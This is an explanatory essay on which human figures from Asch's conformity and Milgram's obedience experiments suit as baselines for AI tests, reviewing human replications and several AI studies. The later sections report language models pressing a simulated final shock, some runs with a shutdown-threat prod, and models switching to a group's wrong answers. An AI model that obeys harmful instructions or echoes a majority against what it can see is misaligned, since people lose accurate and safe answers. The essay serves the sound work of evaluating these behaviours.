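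Hodges and Geyer offer a simpler explanation: social psychologists want to warn students and policymakers about certain dangers and worry that a complicated message won't get through. Asch himself supplied some of the material for such warnings when he wrote in 1955 that it was "a matter of concern" that intelligent, well-meaning young people were willing to call white black. Read the Sequences quotes this remark, but two sentences after it, Asch warned against overly pessimistic conclusions and wrote that "the capacities for independence are not to be underestimated".

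### How large the effect was

Textbooks can reasonably give most of their attention to the wrong answers, because the task was so easy that the right ones hardly need explaining. Just hearing a group of people say the wrong number raised the error rate more than fiftyfold. Of the 37 people who judged alone, 35 (95%) made no errors on the critical comparisons, compared with only 24% of those who faced the majority.

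Jetten and Hornsey reply that the experiment was almost ideally designed to produce conformity. A student who disagreed risked immediate ridicule, while a wrong answer about a line had no consequences for him and betrayed no belief he cared about. They cite later research in which people who held a minority view on a social issue important to them hardly conformed. They therefore find it striking that students still contradicted the group about twice as often as they agreed with it.

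The two sides use different baselines. Asch's students made far more errors than people who judge alone, but they were remarkably independent compared with the uncritical submission that Asch thought earlier theories predicted. Asch held both views, and wrote that the majority's effect was considerable but not "even the strongest force at work", since most answers were still correct.

The first comparison is the more useful human baseline, because a developer can repeat it by asking a model the same questions with and without a group. The 36.7% should appear next to the 0.7%, so that readers can see how much of it the group produced. Given Jetten and Hornsey's reply, the 36.7% is a reasonable guide to how people behave when a wrong answer has no consequences for them. It is probably too high for questions on which they have a firm view and a wrong answer would have consequences.

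### Yielding as a form of respect

Hodges and Geyer question the assumption behind all of this, that a wrong answer is a failure of eyesight, confidence or courage. They argue that a student owed the experimenter an honest report but also had to show the other students that he took them seriously, and someone who contradicts a whole group 12 times in a row can seem arrogant. In their view, a student who disagreed nine times and agreed three made it clear what he saw while acknowledging that the others saw something else.

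The median student contradicted the group nine times and agreed with its wrong answer three times. Hodges says this pattern developed as each answer affected the next, and he doesn't think students planned it. Asch describes one student who never gave in but found another way to be polite. He answered "Three, sir" when he had to contradict the group, and dropped the "sir" when everyone agreed. Hodges and Geyer think he was signalling to the other students that his duty to the experimenter left him no choice.

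Of the 59 students in Asch's data who were neither fully independent nor almost always compliant on the other trials, 27 chose a compromise line at least once, compared with eight of the 64 at the two extremes. So the students who alternated between the group and the truth were also more likely to choose an answer in between, as one would expect if they were trying to do justice to both.

Hodges and Geyer also predict that people will agree more often with strangers than with friends, because friends can be blunt with each other. Most theories of conformity predict the opposite. The private college, where students often knew each other, did have the lowest error rate. But the difference could be due to chance, and those students had also been brought up to value independence.

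Occasional doubt is a simpler explanation for the same students' mixture of right and wrong answers, and it fits about as well. A student who is slightly unsettled by the group may follow it when he feels least certain and trust himself otherwise. The higher error rate for long lines suggests something like this, although a polite student might just as well choose to give way where the mistake was least obvious. Neither politeness nor occasional doubt accounts well for the 29 students who never gave in or the 35 who gave in on at least eight trials, so Hodges and Geyer's proposal is most plausible for the middle half of the sample.

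If they are right even about that half, a common practice, giving a model each question in a new conversation, removes one of the reasons people had for yielding. Asch's students remembered their earlier answers and knew the group had heard them, so they could make up for one disagreement by agreeing later. A model can't do this when every critical trial is its first. To give it the same opportunity, a developer would have to keep all 18 comparisons in one conversation, including the group's answers and the model's own.

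## Choosing an Asch condition, population and period

Asch's 36.7% comes from students who answered aloud in front of a unanimous group, usually of seven to nine people. In many AI tests, a model reads the other answers as text, and the group may be smaller or divided. Asch tested several such changes, and later researchers repeated his experiment in other countries and decades, so there are many other human figures to choose from.

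### The size of the group

Asch varied the number of people who gave the wrong answer from one to 15.

| Opponents | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 3.6% | 13.6% | 31.8% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 37.1% | 35.1% | 31.2% |

One opponent had very little effect, while three had nearly as much as any larger group. If a model reads one other agent's wrong answer and repeats it 20% of the time, that rate is well below 36.7% but more than five times the rate of people who faced a single opponent.

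Asch's exact group sizes are doubtful because his reports contradict each other, as Bond (2005) points out in *Group Size and Conformity*. The largest group has 16 members in the 1951 report but 10 to 15 in a reprint a year later. The largest sample in the 1951 report faced a group of eight, but the 1955 article doesn't include that size.

Bond combined 125 experiments that used line tasks like Asch's. When people answered publicly and face to face, groups of three to seven had similar effects, which supports Asch. Over the whole range, each extra opponent added about 0.06 standard deviations, or roughly two percentage points if people varied as much as Asch's students did. When people answered privately from separate booths, each extra opponent added nearer three points, but only ten experiments with two or more opponents used booths.

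### Allies and other dissenters

When one other person in the room gave correct answers throughout, students made a quarter as many errors, which would be an error rate of about 9%. FORRT's *Conformity*, a teaching text, gives 5%.

A dissenter reduced errors even when the dissenter was also wrong. In one version, the majority chose the worst of the three lines and one person chose the less extreme wrong line. Errors fell by about a third, to roughly 25%, and most were the less extreme kind. When the majority chose the less extreme wrong line and the dissenter chose the worst one, errors fell to 9%. Asch concluded that dissent in itself made people more independent. The extreme dissenter may also have made the others seem less reliable as judges.

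Asch gave 27 students an ally for the first six trials, and 18 of them made no errors in those trials. When the ally then joined the majority, the students gave in about as often as people who had been alone from the start. When the ally instead left the room, supposedly for an appointment with the dean, the students' errors rose less than when he switched sides.

A developer who shows a model five agents' answers, one of them correct, should therefore compare the model's error rate with the 5% to 9% for students who had an ally. If the agents answer in several rounds and the correct one switches to the majority's answer, the error rate for students facing a unanimous group is a closer comparison.

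### Answers given in writing

In one variation in his 1956 report, Asch had the student arrive "late" and write his answers down while the others spoke theirs. The 14 students who did this were wrong on 12.5% of the critical trials, and none followed the majority when it chose the worst line. With so few students, the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 21%. Their answers weren't fully private, since 13 of the 14 assumed that the experimenter would compare them with the majority's.

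In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard hid the group from view. Students sat behind partitions and answered by pressing a button, while lights on a panel showed what three others had supposedly answered. When they could see the lines they were judging, they followed the majority's error an average of 2.77 times in 12 (23%), compared with 3.00 times (25%) for students who sat face to face with three actors. Students who wrote down their own answer before learning the others' made fewer errors, between 5% and 9%. A model that answers alone first and then sees the group's answers should be compared with those students.

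The booths are the closest of these conditions to a model that reads other agents' answers as text, because the students saw the answers without hearing a voice or seeing a face. But only 13 students took part in the basic version, and some of them didn't realize that their answers were anonymous. Asch had suggested telling a student how a group had judged the lines and then having him write his own answer, which would be even closer. According to Bond, nobody had used Asch's line task in this way by 2005.

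Bond's comparison casts some doubt on how much privacy matters. Across the 125 experiments, the effects were broadly similar whether people answered publicly or privately, and whether they sat together or in booths. But only 15 experiments used private answers, and those 15 may have differed from the others in ways that Bond could not adjust for. Asch's comparison is small, but it changed little except how the student answered.

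Whether a model's answer counts as private depends on the prompt. If researchers tell the model that the other agents will read its reply, Asch's students who answered aloud are a better match than those who wrote their answers down.

### Changes to the questions

Asch also changed the task while keeping a unanimous majority and spoken answers.

| Change | Students | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
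| Judging the brightness of discs instead of lines | 11 | 39% |
| Much thinner lines | 11 | 24.5% |
| 36 critical trials instead of 12 | 19 | 37.6% |
| Two lines to choose from instead of three | 17 | 40.8% |
| A warning that the experimenter would check the answers with a ruler | 11 | 36.7% |
| Majority wrong on every trial after the first two | 14 | 53.0% |
| Majority right on 26 of 32 trials | 14 | 26.2% |

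The last two rows matter when designing a test, because it is easy to write one in which the other agents are always wrong. People may have given in twice as often when the group was always wrong as when it was usually right, but the difference was not statistically significant, and each version had only 14 students.

The longer series is a useful comparison for a model that answers dozens of questions. Of the 19 students, 13 (68%) gave at least one wrong answer in 36 trials. None gave their first wrong answer after the eighth trial, so the share of people who ever give in seems to level off early.

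The size of the majority's mistake had a clearer effect. In a version with 18 students, the error rate was 57% when the majority was wrong by a quarter of an inch and 26% when it was wrong by three quarters of an inch. Some errors on the smaller differences may have been honest misjudgements, so a developer needs to know how often people get each question wrong on their own.

### Repetitions in 17 countries

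Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, collected 133 experiments with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. All the experiments used line judgements and a unanimous majority, some with face-to-face groups and others with booths. For each experiment, they subtracted the average number of errors without a group from the average with one, then divided by the standard deviation among the people who faced the group. The average result was 0.92, a large effect.

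The average error rate was 29% across all the experiments and 25% in those that closely followed Asch's 1956 procedure. Asch's own figure of 36.7% is therefore on the high side for that procedure. Results from individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%, a much wider spread than chance alone would produce.

Bond and Smith found a decline in the United States, where 97 of the 133 experiments took place. After they adjusted for features such as group size and the share of women, the effect fell by 0.008 standard deviations a year. Given the spread among Asch's students, that is about ten percentage points over 40 years. Without those adjustments, the link with the year was weaker and not statistically significant, so the evidence for a decline depends partly on whether they adjusted for the right features. Half of the 133 experiments had appeared by 1968, so relatively few cover later years.

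To compare countries, they used three international surveys of *individualism*, the degree to which people put personal goals ahead of those of their group. Conformity was lower in more individualistic countries on all three surveys. On the best-known index, Geert Hofstede's, which runs from roughly 0 to 100, a score 50 points higher was associated with conformity about 11 percentage points lower.

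This is better evidence than a comparison of two countries, but it doesn't provide national baselines, because ten of the 17 countries contributed only one experiment each. A developer who wants a figure for Kuwaiti or Ghanaian users would rely on one group of people, much as with the national obedience rates from repetitions of Milgram's experiment.

Participants' sex mattered more for conformity than for obedience. In the American experiments, the effect was 1.04 for women and 0.85 for men, a gap of about six percentage points using the same spread as before. Asch tested only men, so his figure is probably somewhat low for a mixed-sex group of Americans at the time.

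### The British students who hardly conformed

According to Simply Psychology's *Asch Conformity Experiment*, Stephen Perrin and Christopher Spencer found almost no conformity when they repeated Asch's experiment with British students in 1980. They called his result a "child of its time" and argued that universities had since come to value individuality and questioning.

They then tested other groups. Psychology Rocks' *Studies of conformity* (2019) reports that young offenders conformed about as much as Asch's students when the majority were probation officers. Bond and Smith add that unemployed West Indians in Britain conformed much more than the white students.

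These results count against an explanation based on the period alone, since all three groups lived in the same country at about the same time. A young offender has good reason to avoid contradicting probation officers, who can affect his future. Asch's students faced other students, who could do little more than laugh at them. The offenders matched Asch's error rate under much stronger pressure, so the match doesn't show that they were as conformist as his students.

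Other European researchers did find substantial conformity among students. Bond and Smith list experiments in Britain, Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal between 1981 and 1995 with rates comparable to Asch's. A third British team found a low level of conformity in 1985 and suggested that the Falklands War had made the country more cohesive. In the United States, Knud Larsen attributed a low rate in 1974 to the questioning attitude of the Vietnam years and a higher one in 1979 to students' greater concern with their careers.

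Bond and Smith object that researchers usually thought of such explanations after seeing their results, and did not measure the attitudes that were supposed to have changed. Chance or differences in procedure could explain many of the same rises and falls. The near-zero result shows that the effect can fail to appear, but it would be a poor baseline even for British students.

### The Swiss repetition

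Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, ran the largest recent repetition of Asch's experiment, with 210 participants recruited on the University of Bern campus in March and April 2021. Each participant joined five actors and answered fifth. The actors gave the same wrong answer on six of the ten line comparisons. All participants received 20 Swiss francs, and a randomly chosen half also earned one franc for each correct answer.

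Franzen and Mader excluded eight people, including three who had recognized Asch's experiment or suspected the actors. Among the 99 remaining participants who earned nothing for accuracy, 33% of the answers on critical trials were wrong. The rate ranged from 10% on the first critical trial to 47% on another. Hardly anyone made a mistake when the actors answered correctly. Among the 103 who earned money for correct answers, the error rate on critical trials was 25%.

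They call the 33% a "perfect replication" of Asch's 36.8%, which is too strong. Their test compared the averages for six trials with those for Asch's 12, and a test on so few values could easily miss a real difference. The spread among participants, calculated from another of their tests, gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 38%. That includes both of Asch's usual figures but is also consistent with a drop of several percentage points. The effect of the payment is also uncertain, with an interval from about one to 16 percentage points.

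The participants then answered five yes-or-no questions about Swiss politics. In some groups, the actors answered yes to the first question and no to the rest, and in others they did the opposite.

| Who should have more power or freedom? | Yes, after the actors said yes | Yes, after the actors said no |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| The employers' association | 44% | 6% |
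| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average gap between the two columns is 38 percentage points. Franzen and Mader call this a conformity rate of 38%, but it is not the share of people who followed the group. When the actors said that the government should have more power, 27% of participants agreed with them, and when the actors said it should not, 97% did. Nobody answered the questions alone, so we can't tell how many people either group of actors persuaded.

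For the lines, the closest equivalent is the gap between errors after a wrong majority and errors after a correct one, which was about 33 points. By that measure, the group had a similar effect on answers about the lines and the political statements. However, the political statements were mild, and Franzen and Mader acknowledge that many participants may have rarely thought about them.

### Whether conformity has declined

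If the American decline had continued at the same rate until 2021, Asch's 37% would have fallen to about 20%. The Swiss result of 33% was clearly higher, but Bond and Smith had no Swiss experiments, so nobody knows whether conformity in Switzerland has fallen, risen or stayed the same. The American trend may also have stopped after the 1990s, and extending a straight line by a quarter of a century is risky in any case.

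Differences between the samples and tasks could hide a decline too. Women made up 61% of the Swiss participants, which might add about four percentage points to their conformity rate if the American gap between men and women applied there. Six of the ten comparisons also involved small differences in line length, and people give in more often on those.

Franzen and Mader conclude that group influence on judgement is universal and "still valid today". There is good evidence that a unanimous group still leads many people to give answers they would not have given alone. The evidence on whether the conformity rate has stayed the same is much weaker, because rates in experiments from a single decade differ by more than the whole estimated decline.

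### Other recent experiments

Kazuo Mori and Miho Arai (2010) found a way to run Asch's experiment without actors. Their participants, 26 Japanese students, wore polarized sunglasses that made the same image look different to different people. One member of a group could therefore disagree with the others about a line while everyone answered honestly. This removes the risk that bad acting will reveal the deception, although some people may have noticed the trick in a later experiment with the same method. The 16 women conformed about as often as Asch's students, while the 10 men hardly conformed at all. This is weak evidence of a sex difference because there were so few men.

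In Bosnia and Herzegovina, Muamer Ušto and colleagues (2019) used five actors and found an error rate of 35%. Franzen and Mader give the sample as 95 students, while *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* (Capuano and Chekroun, 2024) gives 76 and reports that 59.2% conformed at least once. That percentage matches 45 of 76, so the other 19 of the 95 may have been a control group.

Asch's error rate was almost the same, but 76% of his students gave in at least once. If both Bosnian figures describe the same people, a smaller share of them gave in, but those who did gave in on about 59% of the critical trials, compared with 48% for Asch's students who gave in. The Bosnian students also conformed more when the majority belonged to their own group. Similarly, an earlier experiment in Japan found much more conformity among friends than among strangers, the opposite of what Hodges and Geyer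 predicted.

Capuano and Chekroun's review covers 48 articles from 2004 onwards, many of them about experiments that replaced the room full of actors. In a virtual-reality version, 63% of 38 people conformed with computer-generated characters. In another experiment, 83% of art students went along at least once with a group that chose an unsuitable punishment for sexual harassment. Both figures are percentages of people, so they should be compared with Asch's 76%, not his 37%. A study in New Zealand found that people conformed to other humans but not to humanoid robots. A prompt should therefore make clear whether the answers shown to the model come from people or from other AI systems, because a figure for human conformity to one can't be assumed to hold for the other.

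### Figures for factual questions

For an easy factual question with the other answers shown as text, the best available figure is the 23% from Deutsch and Gerard's booth condition, if at least three others agree and nobody dissents. Asch's 12.5% for written answers is a reasonable second figure. If the prompt describes a room in which the model must speak after several other people, the 36.7% is a closer match, and the 25% average from close replications should appear next to it.

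None of these figures is a suitable comparison for hard questions, where it can be sensible to trust several people who agree. For a difficult quiz or a medical exam, the developer would have to test people on the same questions with and without the group's answers.

### Figures for opinions

The Swiss gap of 38 points is a suitable comparison for a test of political opinions if the developer runs each question twice, once with a group that says yes and once with a group that says no. A model that answers yes in 90% of runs after the first group and 40% after the second has a gap of 50 points, so it conformed more than the Swiss participants did.

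If the developer compares answers given with and without a group, a better match is an older experiment by Richard Crutchfield, described by Franzen and Mader. In 1955, 19% of 40 people who judged alone agreed that society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of 50 people who saw others agree. This 39-point gap comes from one statement and a 1950s American sample.

Both figures are probably too high for matters of conviction. People barely conform on these, and Jetten and Hornsey add that people sometimes move further from the majority. Capuano and Chekroun include an online discussion of torture in which people with strong moral convictions were better at resisting the majority, both in public and in private. A model that gives up a firm ethical position under group pressure in 38% of runs would therefore be much more pliable than people with strong convictions.

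### Figures for tasks with something at stake

A reward for accuracy can reduce or increase conformity. Franzen and Mader report their own result and describe several earlier experiments, which appear below with Deutsch and Gerard's.

| Reward | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One franc for each correct answer | Lines | Errors fell from 33% to 25% |
| $20 for the most accurate 12% of people | Easy eyewitness task | Errors fell by about half, to 15% |
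| $20 for the most accurate 12% of people | Hard eyewitness task | Conformity rose |
| Up to $3 for each correct answer | Online trivia, with the most popular answer shown | More answers matched the popular one |
| Individual reward | Lines seen through polarized glasses | Conformity disappeared, but only 10 people took part |
| Theatre tickets for the most accurate groups | Lines, answered from booths | Errors rose from 23% to 47% |

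Most of these results make sense if people want to be right. A reward gives them a reason to trust their eyes when the task is easy and the group when it is hard. The version with theatre tickets is the exception, because agreeing with a wrong answer made the group less likely to win them. Seven of the 15 students in that version mentioned feeling obliged to the others, which nobody did without the shared reward.

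The Swiss 25% is the best choice for an easy task in which only the model gains or loses, alongside the unpaid 33%. The 47% is a closer match when a team of agents shares the result, although it comes from only 15 students. The rewards in these experiments were small, and at worst a participant who answered wrongly missed a prize. Asch's line of research has no comparable figure for a model that is told its mistake will injure a patient.

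## What AI studies have used as their human baseline

Researchers who give Milgram's experiment to language models usually cite the 65% from Condition 1, and those who adapt Asch's cite 32% or 37%. But their tests often differ from the originals in the script, the rules for refusing and the way results are counted, so readers need to check whether the human figure is comparable in each study.

### Simulated teachers

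One of the oldest studies has the best match between its script and its human baseline. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Gati Aher, Rosa Arriaga and Adam Kalai used text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT. They wrote each session as a story about a named participant, such as Ms. Wagner, and had the model continue it with what the participant did at each shock level, rather than asking the model what it would do itself. The 100 names combined "Mr." and "Ms." with 50 common surnames from five racial groups.

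A program supplied the learner's behavior. It also gave the four prods when the participant disobeyed, starting again from Prod 1 at each new stage. The learner never spoke, but he pounded on the wall late in the session and then fell silent, much as in Condition 1. That condition, in which 26 of 40 people finished, was therefore the right comparison for the simulated teachers, of whom 75 of 100 finished. The simulated rate was 10 percentage points higher than the human rate, with a 95% interval from 7 points lower to 27 points higher. The simulated teachers who stopped early also did so at a similar stage to the human participants, with 23 of the 25 stopping after 300 volts.

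The rules for stopping were looser than Milgram's. The model also had to classify each sentence it had written as a shock, a refusal or the end of the experiment. If it chose the end of the experiment, the run stopped without any prods. One simulated participant ended the experiment by pressing a red stop button that the model had invented. Milgram's experimenter would have prodded someone who said he was leaving, so stopping was probably easier for the simulated participants.

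The model could have learned Milgram's result from its training text, so Aher and colleagues also invented a study of sleepy drivers. To wake a woman who was driving dangerously, the participant had to briefly submerge her in water. After the 20th submersion, she stopped the car and kept honking the horn. Again, 75 of 100 simulated participants continued after she stopped responding. Nobody has run this version on people, so it has no human baseline. The identical count suggests that the model wasn't just reproducing a famous result, although the new story followed the same schedule of punishments and protests.

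In *Assessing Social Alignment*, Ivan Zakazov and colleagues repeated Milgram's shock procedure with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and plotted the results next to his. Without a personality prompt, DeepSeek-V3 rarely withdrew before the learner started pounding, much like Milgram's participants. The other two models began to withdraw earlier.

These results leave out some refusals. The researchers removed runs in which the model departed from the story, and they dropped Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it kept apologizing that it couldn't pretend. These exclusions are reasonable in a study of how well models imitate people, but a study of harmful obedience needs to count refusals. Suppose a model obeys to the end in 40 of 50 usable runs and declines to play along in ten more. Excluding those ten runs raises its obedience rate from 67% to 80%.

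Zakazov and colleagues also checked whether personality had the same effect on models as on people. In a 2015 study by Bègue and colleagues, more agreeable people gave stronger shocks. When the prompt described the teacher as extremely agreeable, GPT-4o withdrew in every run before the learner started pounding, and the other two models also stopped earlier than usual. A model could therefore match the 65% on average and still respond to a change in the participant's personality in the opposite way from people.

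### Eleven models and twelve buttons

Pihlakas and Dagohoy had the model play the teacher, while a program supplied fixed lines for the experimenter and the learner. The learner flinched after the third button, called the shock very painful after the seventh, asked to stop the experiment after the ninth and tenth, and stopped responding after the eleventh. They tested 11 models whose trained weights anyone can download, and switched off content filters.

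They made eight versions, one for each combination of three optional changes. With the first change, the program deleted the model's comments from the conversation. With the second, the last prod was a threat to shut the model down. With the third, the program pressed every odd-numbered button itself and recorded the press as the model's own.

Each model did 30 runs in each version, for a total of 2,640 runs. The paper cites Milgram's 65% and concludes that most models reached or approached the final shock. According to its tables, models pressed the last button in 800 runs (30%). In the 330 runs of the version closest to Milgram's, with comments kept and no threats or forced presses, they pressed it 65 times (20%).

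The paper's conclusion fits each model's highest button across all runs better than it fits a typical run. In the version closest to Milgram's, every model reached at least the eighth button in at least one run. But the highest button in 30 runs can't be compared with an obedience rate, because among any 30 teachers in Condition 1, at least one was almost certain to reach 450 volts.

| Model | Pressed the last button | Replies in an unusable format |
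|---|---|---|
| LFM2-24B-A2B | 28 of 30 | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 20 of 30 | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 15 of 30 | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1 of 30 | 37.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 1 of 30 | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 of 30 | 19.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 30 | 8.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0 of 30 | 2.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0 of 30 | 0.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0 of 30 | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 of 30 | 0% |

Three models account for 63 of the 65 completed runs. LFM2 finished 93% of its runs, a clearly higher rate than that of people in Milgram's standard conditions, while six models never finished a run. It would therefore be misleading to conclude from the overall completion rate of 20% that these models were less obedient than people.

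Since the learner speaks and asks to stop, Condition 2's 62.5% is a closer match than the 65%. That choice matters much less than two differences in procedure. Milgram's learner first demanded to be let out at the tenth of 30 switches, which left 20 more to press. In the text version he first asks after the ninth of 12 buttons, with only three to go, so a model has less to get through after his request. On the other hand, the limit of five prods per session makes it easier for a run to end in refusal. The two differences work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. (The paper also gives Milgram's machine 20 buttons instead of 30.)

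The other seven versions have no human baseline, because Milgram never threatened a teacher or pressed switches for him. Models finished almost the same share of runs with the shutdown threat (31%) as without it (30%). They finished 35% of runs when some switches were pressed for them and 26% when none were. But the forced presses left them six decisions instead of 12, so they had fewer chances to refuse.

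### Refusals lost to formatting rules

The model had to begin each reply with "PRESSED" or "REFUSE". If it didn't, the program searched the rest of the reply for certain words. If it found none of them, it deleted the reply from the conversation and asked again. The program therefore treated "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" as no answer, even though it is a refusal in ordinary English. On the next attempt, the model had no record of its refusal and might press the button.

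Suppose a model presses a certain button in one reply out of ten and refuses in the other nine, always in an unusable format. The program allows ten attempts, so the chance that the model presses the button is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the model refused in the correct format and the prods didn't change how often it refused, the session would end after six refusals, and the chance would be 47%. The first result matches Milgram's 65% by coincidence, but the example shows how a formatting rule could make a model that usually refuses look as obedient as his participants.

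This may have happened with gpt-oss-20B. It finished 20 of 30 runs (67%), the closest match to Milgram in the table, but about 40% of its replies were unusable. Pihlakas and Dagohoy think most unusable replies were refusals, but they note that nobody has confirmed this yet. The high rates for LFM2 and Gemma have a different cause, since almost all their replies followed the format.

The order in which the program searched for words could also turn a refusal into a shock. If a reply didn't start with a recognized word, the program looked for "pressed" anywhere in it before looking for "refuse". A model that wrote "That button should not be pressed" would therefore have given a shock. It's unclear how often this happened, but someone could count the cases in the researchers' published transcripts.

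A run ended after ten unusable replies to the same request and counted as a refusal, which favored the model. Of the two gpt-oss models' 480 runs, 65 ended this way.

Milgram's experimenter could understand a refusal in any wording, and the teacher remembered refusing. Pihlakas and Dagohoy recommend training models to refuse in the required format, which would help in real systems that discard replies they can't parse. For a result to compare with Milgram's 65% obedience rate, a researcher can more easily fix the scoring by having a person or another model read the unusable replies.

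### The 79% result

Ziv Ben-Zion, a brain researcher at the University of Haifa, told CTech that his team had tested two versions of ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese open model Kimi. He compares the models' 79% obedience rate, or 63 of 80 runs, with Milgram's 65%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from Milgram's Condition 1 runs from about 4 percentage points below the human rate to 31 above it. The result therefore wouldn't establish that the models were more obedient than people, even if the procedures had been identical.

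The interview's description of Milgram's experiment mixes two conditions. Ben-Zion mentions a learner who pleads for the experiment to stop, and says that every participant reached at least 300 volts. All participants did so in Condition 1, where the learner never spoke. In Condition 5, where the learner pleaded, seven of 40 people had stopped by 150 volts.

A larger problem is that the models and Milgram's participants may have been told different things about what the shocks would do. Ben-Zion says that the models knew 450 volts could be fatal, and that Milgram's participants had been told the same. But Milgram's experimenter assured worried participants that the shocks would do no permanent damage. If the models received no such assurance, they continued despite a description of the shocks that should have made people more likely to refuse. In that case, 65% is too high a human baseline,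 and the models may compare worse with people than the 14-point gap suggests.

Afterwards, the models rated the 450-volt shock as less moral than the 300-volt one, and Ben-Zion concludes that they understood what they were doing was wrong and obeyed anyway. The ratings show that the models could tell which act was worse, but not that they believed there was a student in the next room.

CTech also reports that nearly 80% of "the models" gave the final shock, but there were only four models, and the percentage refers to runs. If each model had 20 runs, there would be 63 completed runs out of 80 if three models always finished and the fourth finished three times, or if all four finished 15 or 16 times each. A developer would need each model's rate to tell these cases apart and judge which systems are safe to use.

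### From Asch's lines to exam questions

The AI studies based on Asch have moved further from the original task. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, describes an early example, the January 2025 test BenchForm by Zhiyuan Weng and colleagues. It gave models reasoning questions instead of lines to compare, and showed them other agents' answers. Models conformed more when the majority was larger or the interaction was longer, and less when the researchers had them reflect on their answers.

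Soffer and colleagues tested models on a text version of Asch's line task, school and university science questions, and logic puzzles. Each model read the same wrong answer from seven others. They counted a trial as conformity if the model switched from the answer it had given alone to the group's. They also varied who the others were, for example by putting the model in "Group Blue" and the others in either Group Blue or Group Green.

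| Who gave the wrong answer | People, as cited | Models answering directly | Models reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group with no stated identity | 32% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The participant's own group | 58% | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Another group | 8% | 7.6% | 5.6% |

The paper credits the 32% to a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues in one place and to Asch's 1951 report in another. The 58% and 8% are from the 1990 experiment. If the 32% is Asch's, the human column combines two experiments done about four decades apart, and differences between them could account for part of the rise to 58%.

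Even if the 32% had a clear source, it would be a poor baseline for the 13.3%. Asch counted every wrong answer, while Soffer and colleagues count only switches to the group's answer. Asch's students spoke in front of the group, while the models read the group's answers as text, a setup closer to the booth experiment, where the figure was 23%. Most importantly, the 13.3% is an average over all the tasks, and Asch did not measure conformity on university science. People tend to follow others more on hard questions, so the right human rate for some of these tasks might be well above 32%.

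The average also depends heavily on one model. Llama 3.2 3B conformed on 40.8% of the questions, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. The average for the other 11 models is about 10.8%.

The study's main finding doesn't depend on the human figures, because Soffer and colleagues compared each model's behavior under different group labels, using the same questions and counting rule. Calling the others Group Green reduced conformity from 13.3% to 4.2%, although the label carried no information about who was right. The human figures matter only for their further claim that belonging to the same group has a much smaller effect on models than on people.

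Their comparison of allies has a similar weakness. In Asch's 1951 report, one person who gave the correct answer cut the error rate from 32% to about 5.5%. When the wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, a correct ally from that group barely changed the error rate (16.4% instead of 16.7%), and the rate was higher (21.4%) with a correct ally from the other group. So an ally did not protect these models the way one protected Asch's students. But Asch's ally had no group label, and students could see from the lines that he was right, whereas a lone dissenter on a chemistry question may seem mistaken.

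### Naming the experiment

Language models' training data includes descriptions of Asch's experiments, which the students he tested could not have read. Bose tested the role of *paradigm recognition*, meaning a model's identification of a test as a famous experiment. Five scripted group members gave the same wrong answer in a shared transcript, and then the model answered. The instructions described the same task as a replication of Asch's conformity experiment in some trials and as routine in others.

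Some trials used lines and others used strings of invented symbols, which the model was less likely to have encountered in this context. Bose also added a sentence about personality to some of the instructions. The "agreeable" version described the model as warm, cooperative and keen on group harmony.

| Model and task | Not named | Named | Named, with the "agreeable" sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
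| Llama 3.1 8B, lines | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, symbols | 0.9% | 0.8% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, lines | 0% | 0.4% | 46.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, symbols | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120B, lines | 0% | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B, symbols | 0% | 39.2% | 85.8% |

Naming the experiment raised conformity from zero to 83.3% in gpt-oss-120B but had no effect on the two Llama models. The 96.7% result also required the sentence about group harmony, which comes close to telling the model to agree. For Llama 3.3 70B, the name and the sentence together had a large effect when the task used lines but hardly any when it used symbols, as one would expect if the model was repeating material about Asch from its training data.

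Bose uses a conformity rate of 37% as the human baseline. Depending on the instructions, gpt-oss-120B is either much less conformist than people or more than twice as conformist. Asch told his students that the experiment was about visual judgement, so the fairer comparison is with the version that doesn't name the experiment. In that version, all three models were far more independent than his students. The models also had an easier task. In one reply, gpt-oss-120B gives the length of the correct line as 15 units, so it was apparently matching numbers rather than judging lengths by eye.

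Bose suggests that some of the conformity in earlier studies may have been a response to the experiment's name. This can't be the whole explanation, because the group instructions that Soffer and colleagues quote don't mention Asch and their models still conformed, though many of their questions were harder. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) reports on another test, in which models did well on a simple visual task when answering alone but gave wrong answers under the influence of a majority. The near-zero rates may hold only when the question is trivial for the model.

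### How far this resembles human disbelief

When a participant in Milgram's experiment suspected that the learner wasn't being hurt, or a model knows it is in Asch's experiment, the result partly measures how the subject behaves in what it takes to be a staged situation. But the model also knows from the name "Asch conformity experiment" what people are supposed to do in it, while Milgram's sceptics had no published result to live up to.

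Some of Asch's own students offer a closer parallel, since they went along with the group to avoid spoiling the experimenter's results. Similarly, when gpt-oss-120B conformed, it stated the correct answer and then wrote that it was following the group. Bose warns against treating such explanations as evidence of what happened inside the model, and suggests more simply that the experiment's name may have worked as an instruction, since it contains the word "conformity". One could test this by giving the experiment a false name, such as that of a memory experiment, and checking whether the model's behavior follows the name or the task.

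In one respect, the evidence about models is better than the evidence about people. People who reported disbelief may have been making excuses, but Bose chose which instructions the model received, so the jump from zero to 83.3% can't be an excuse invented later.

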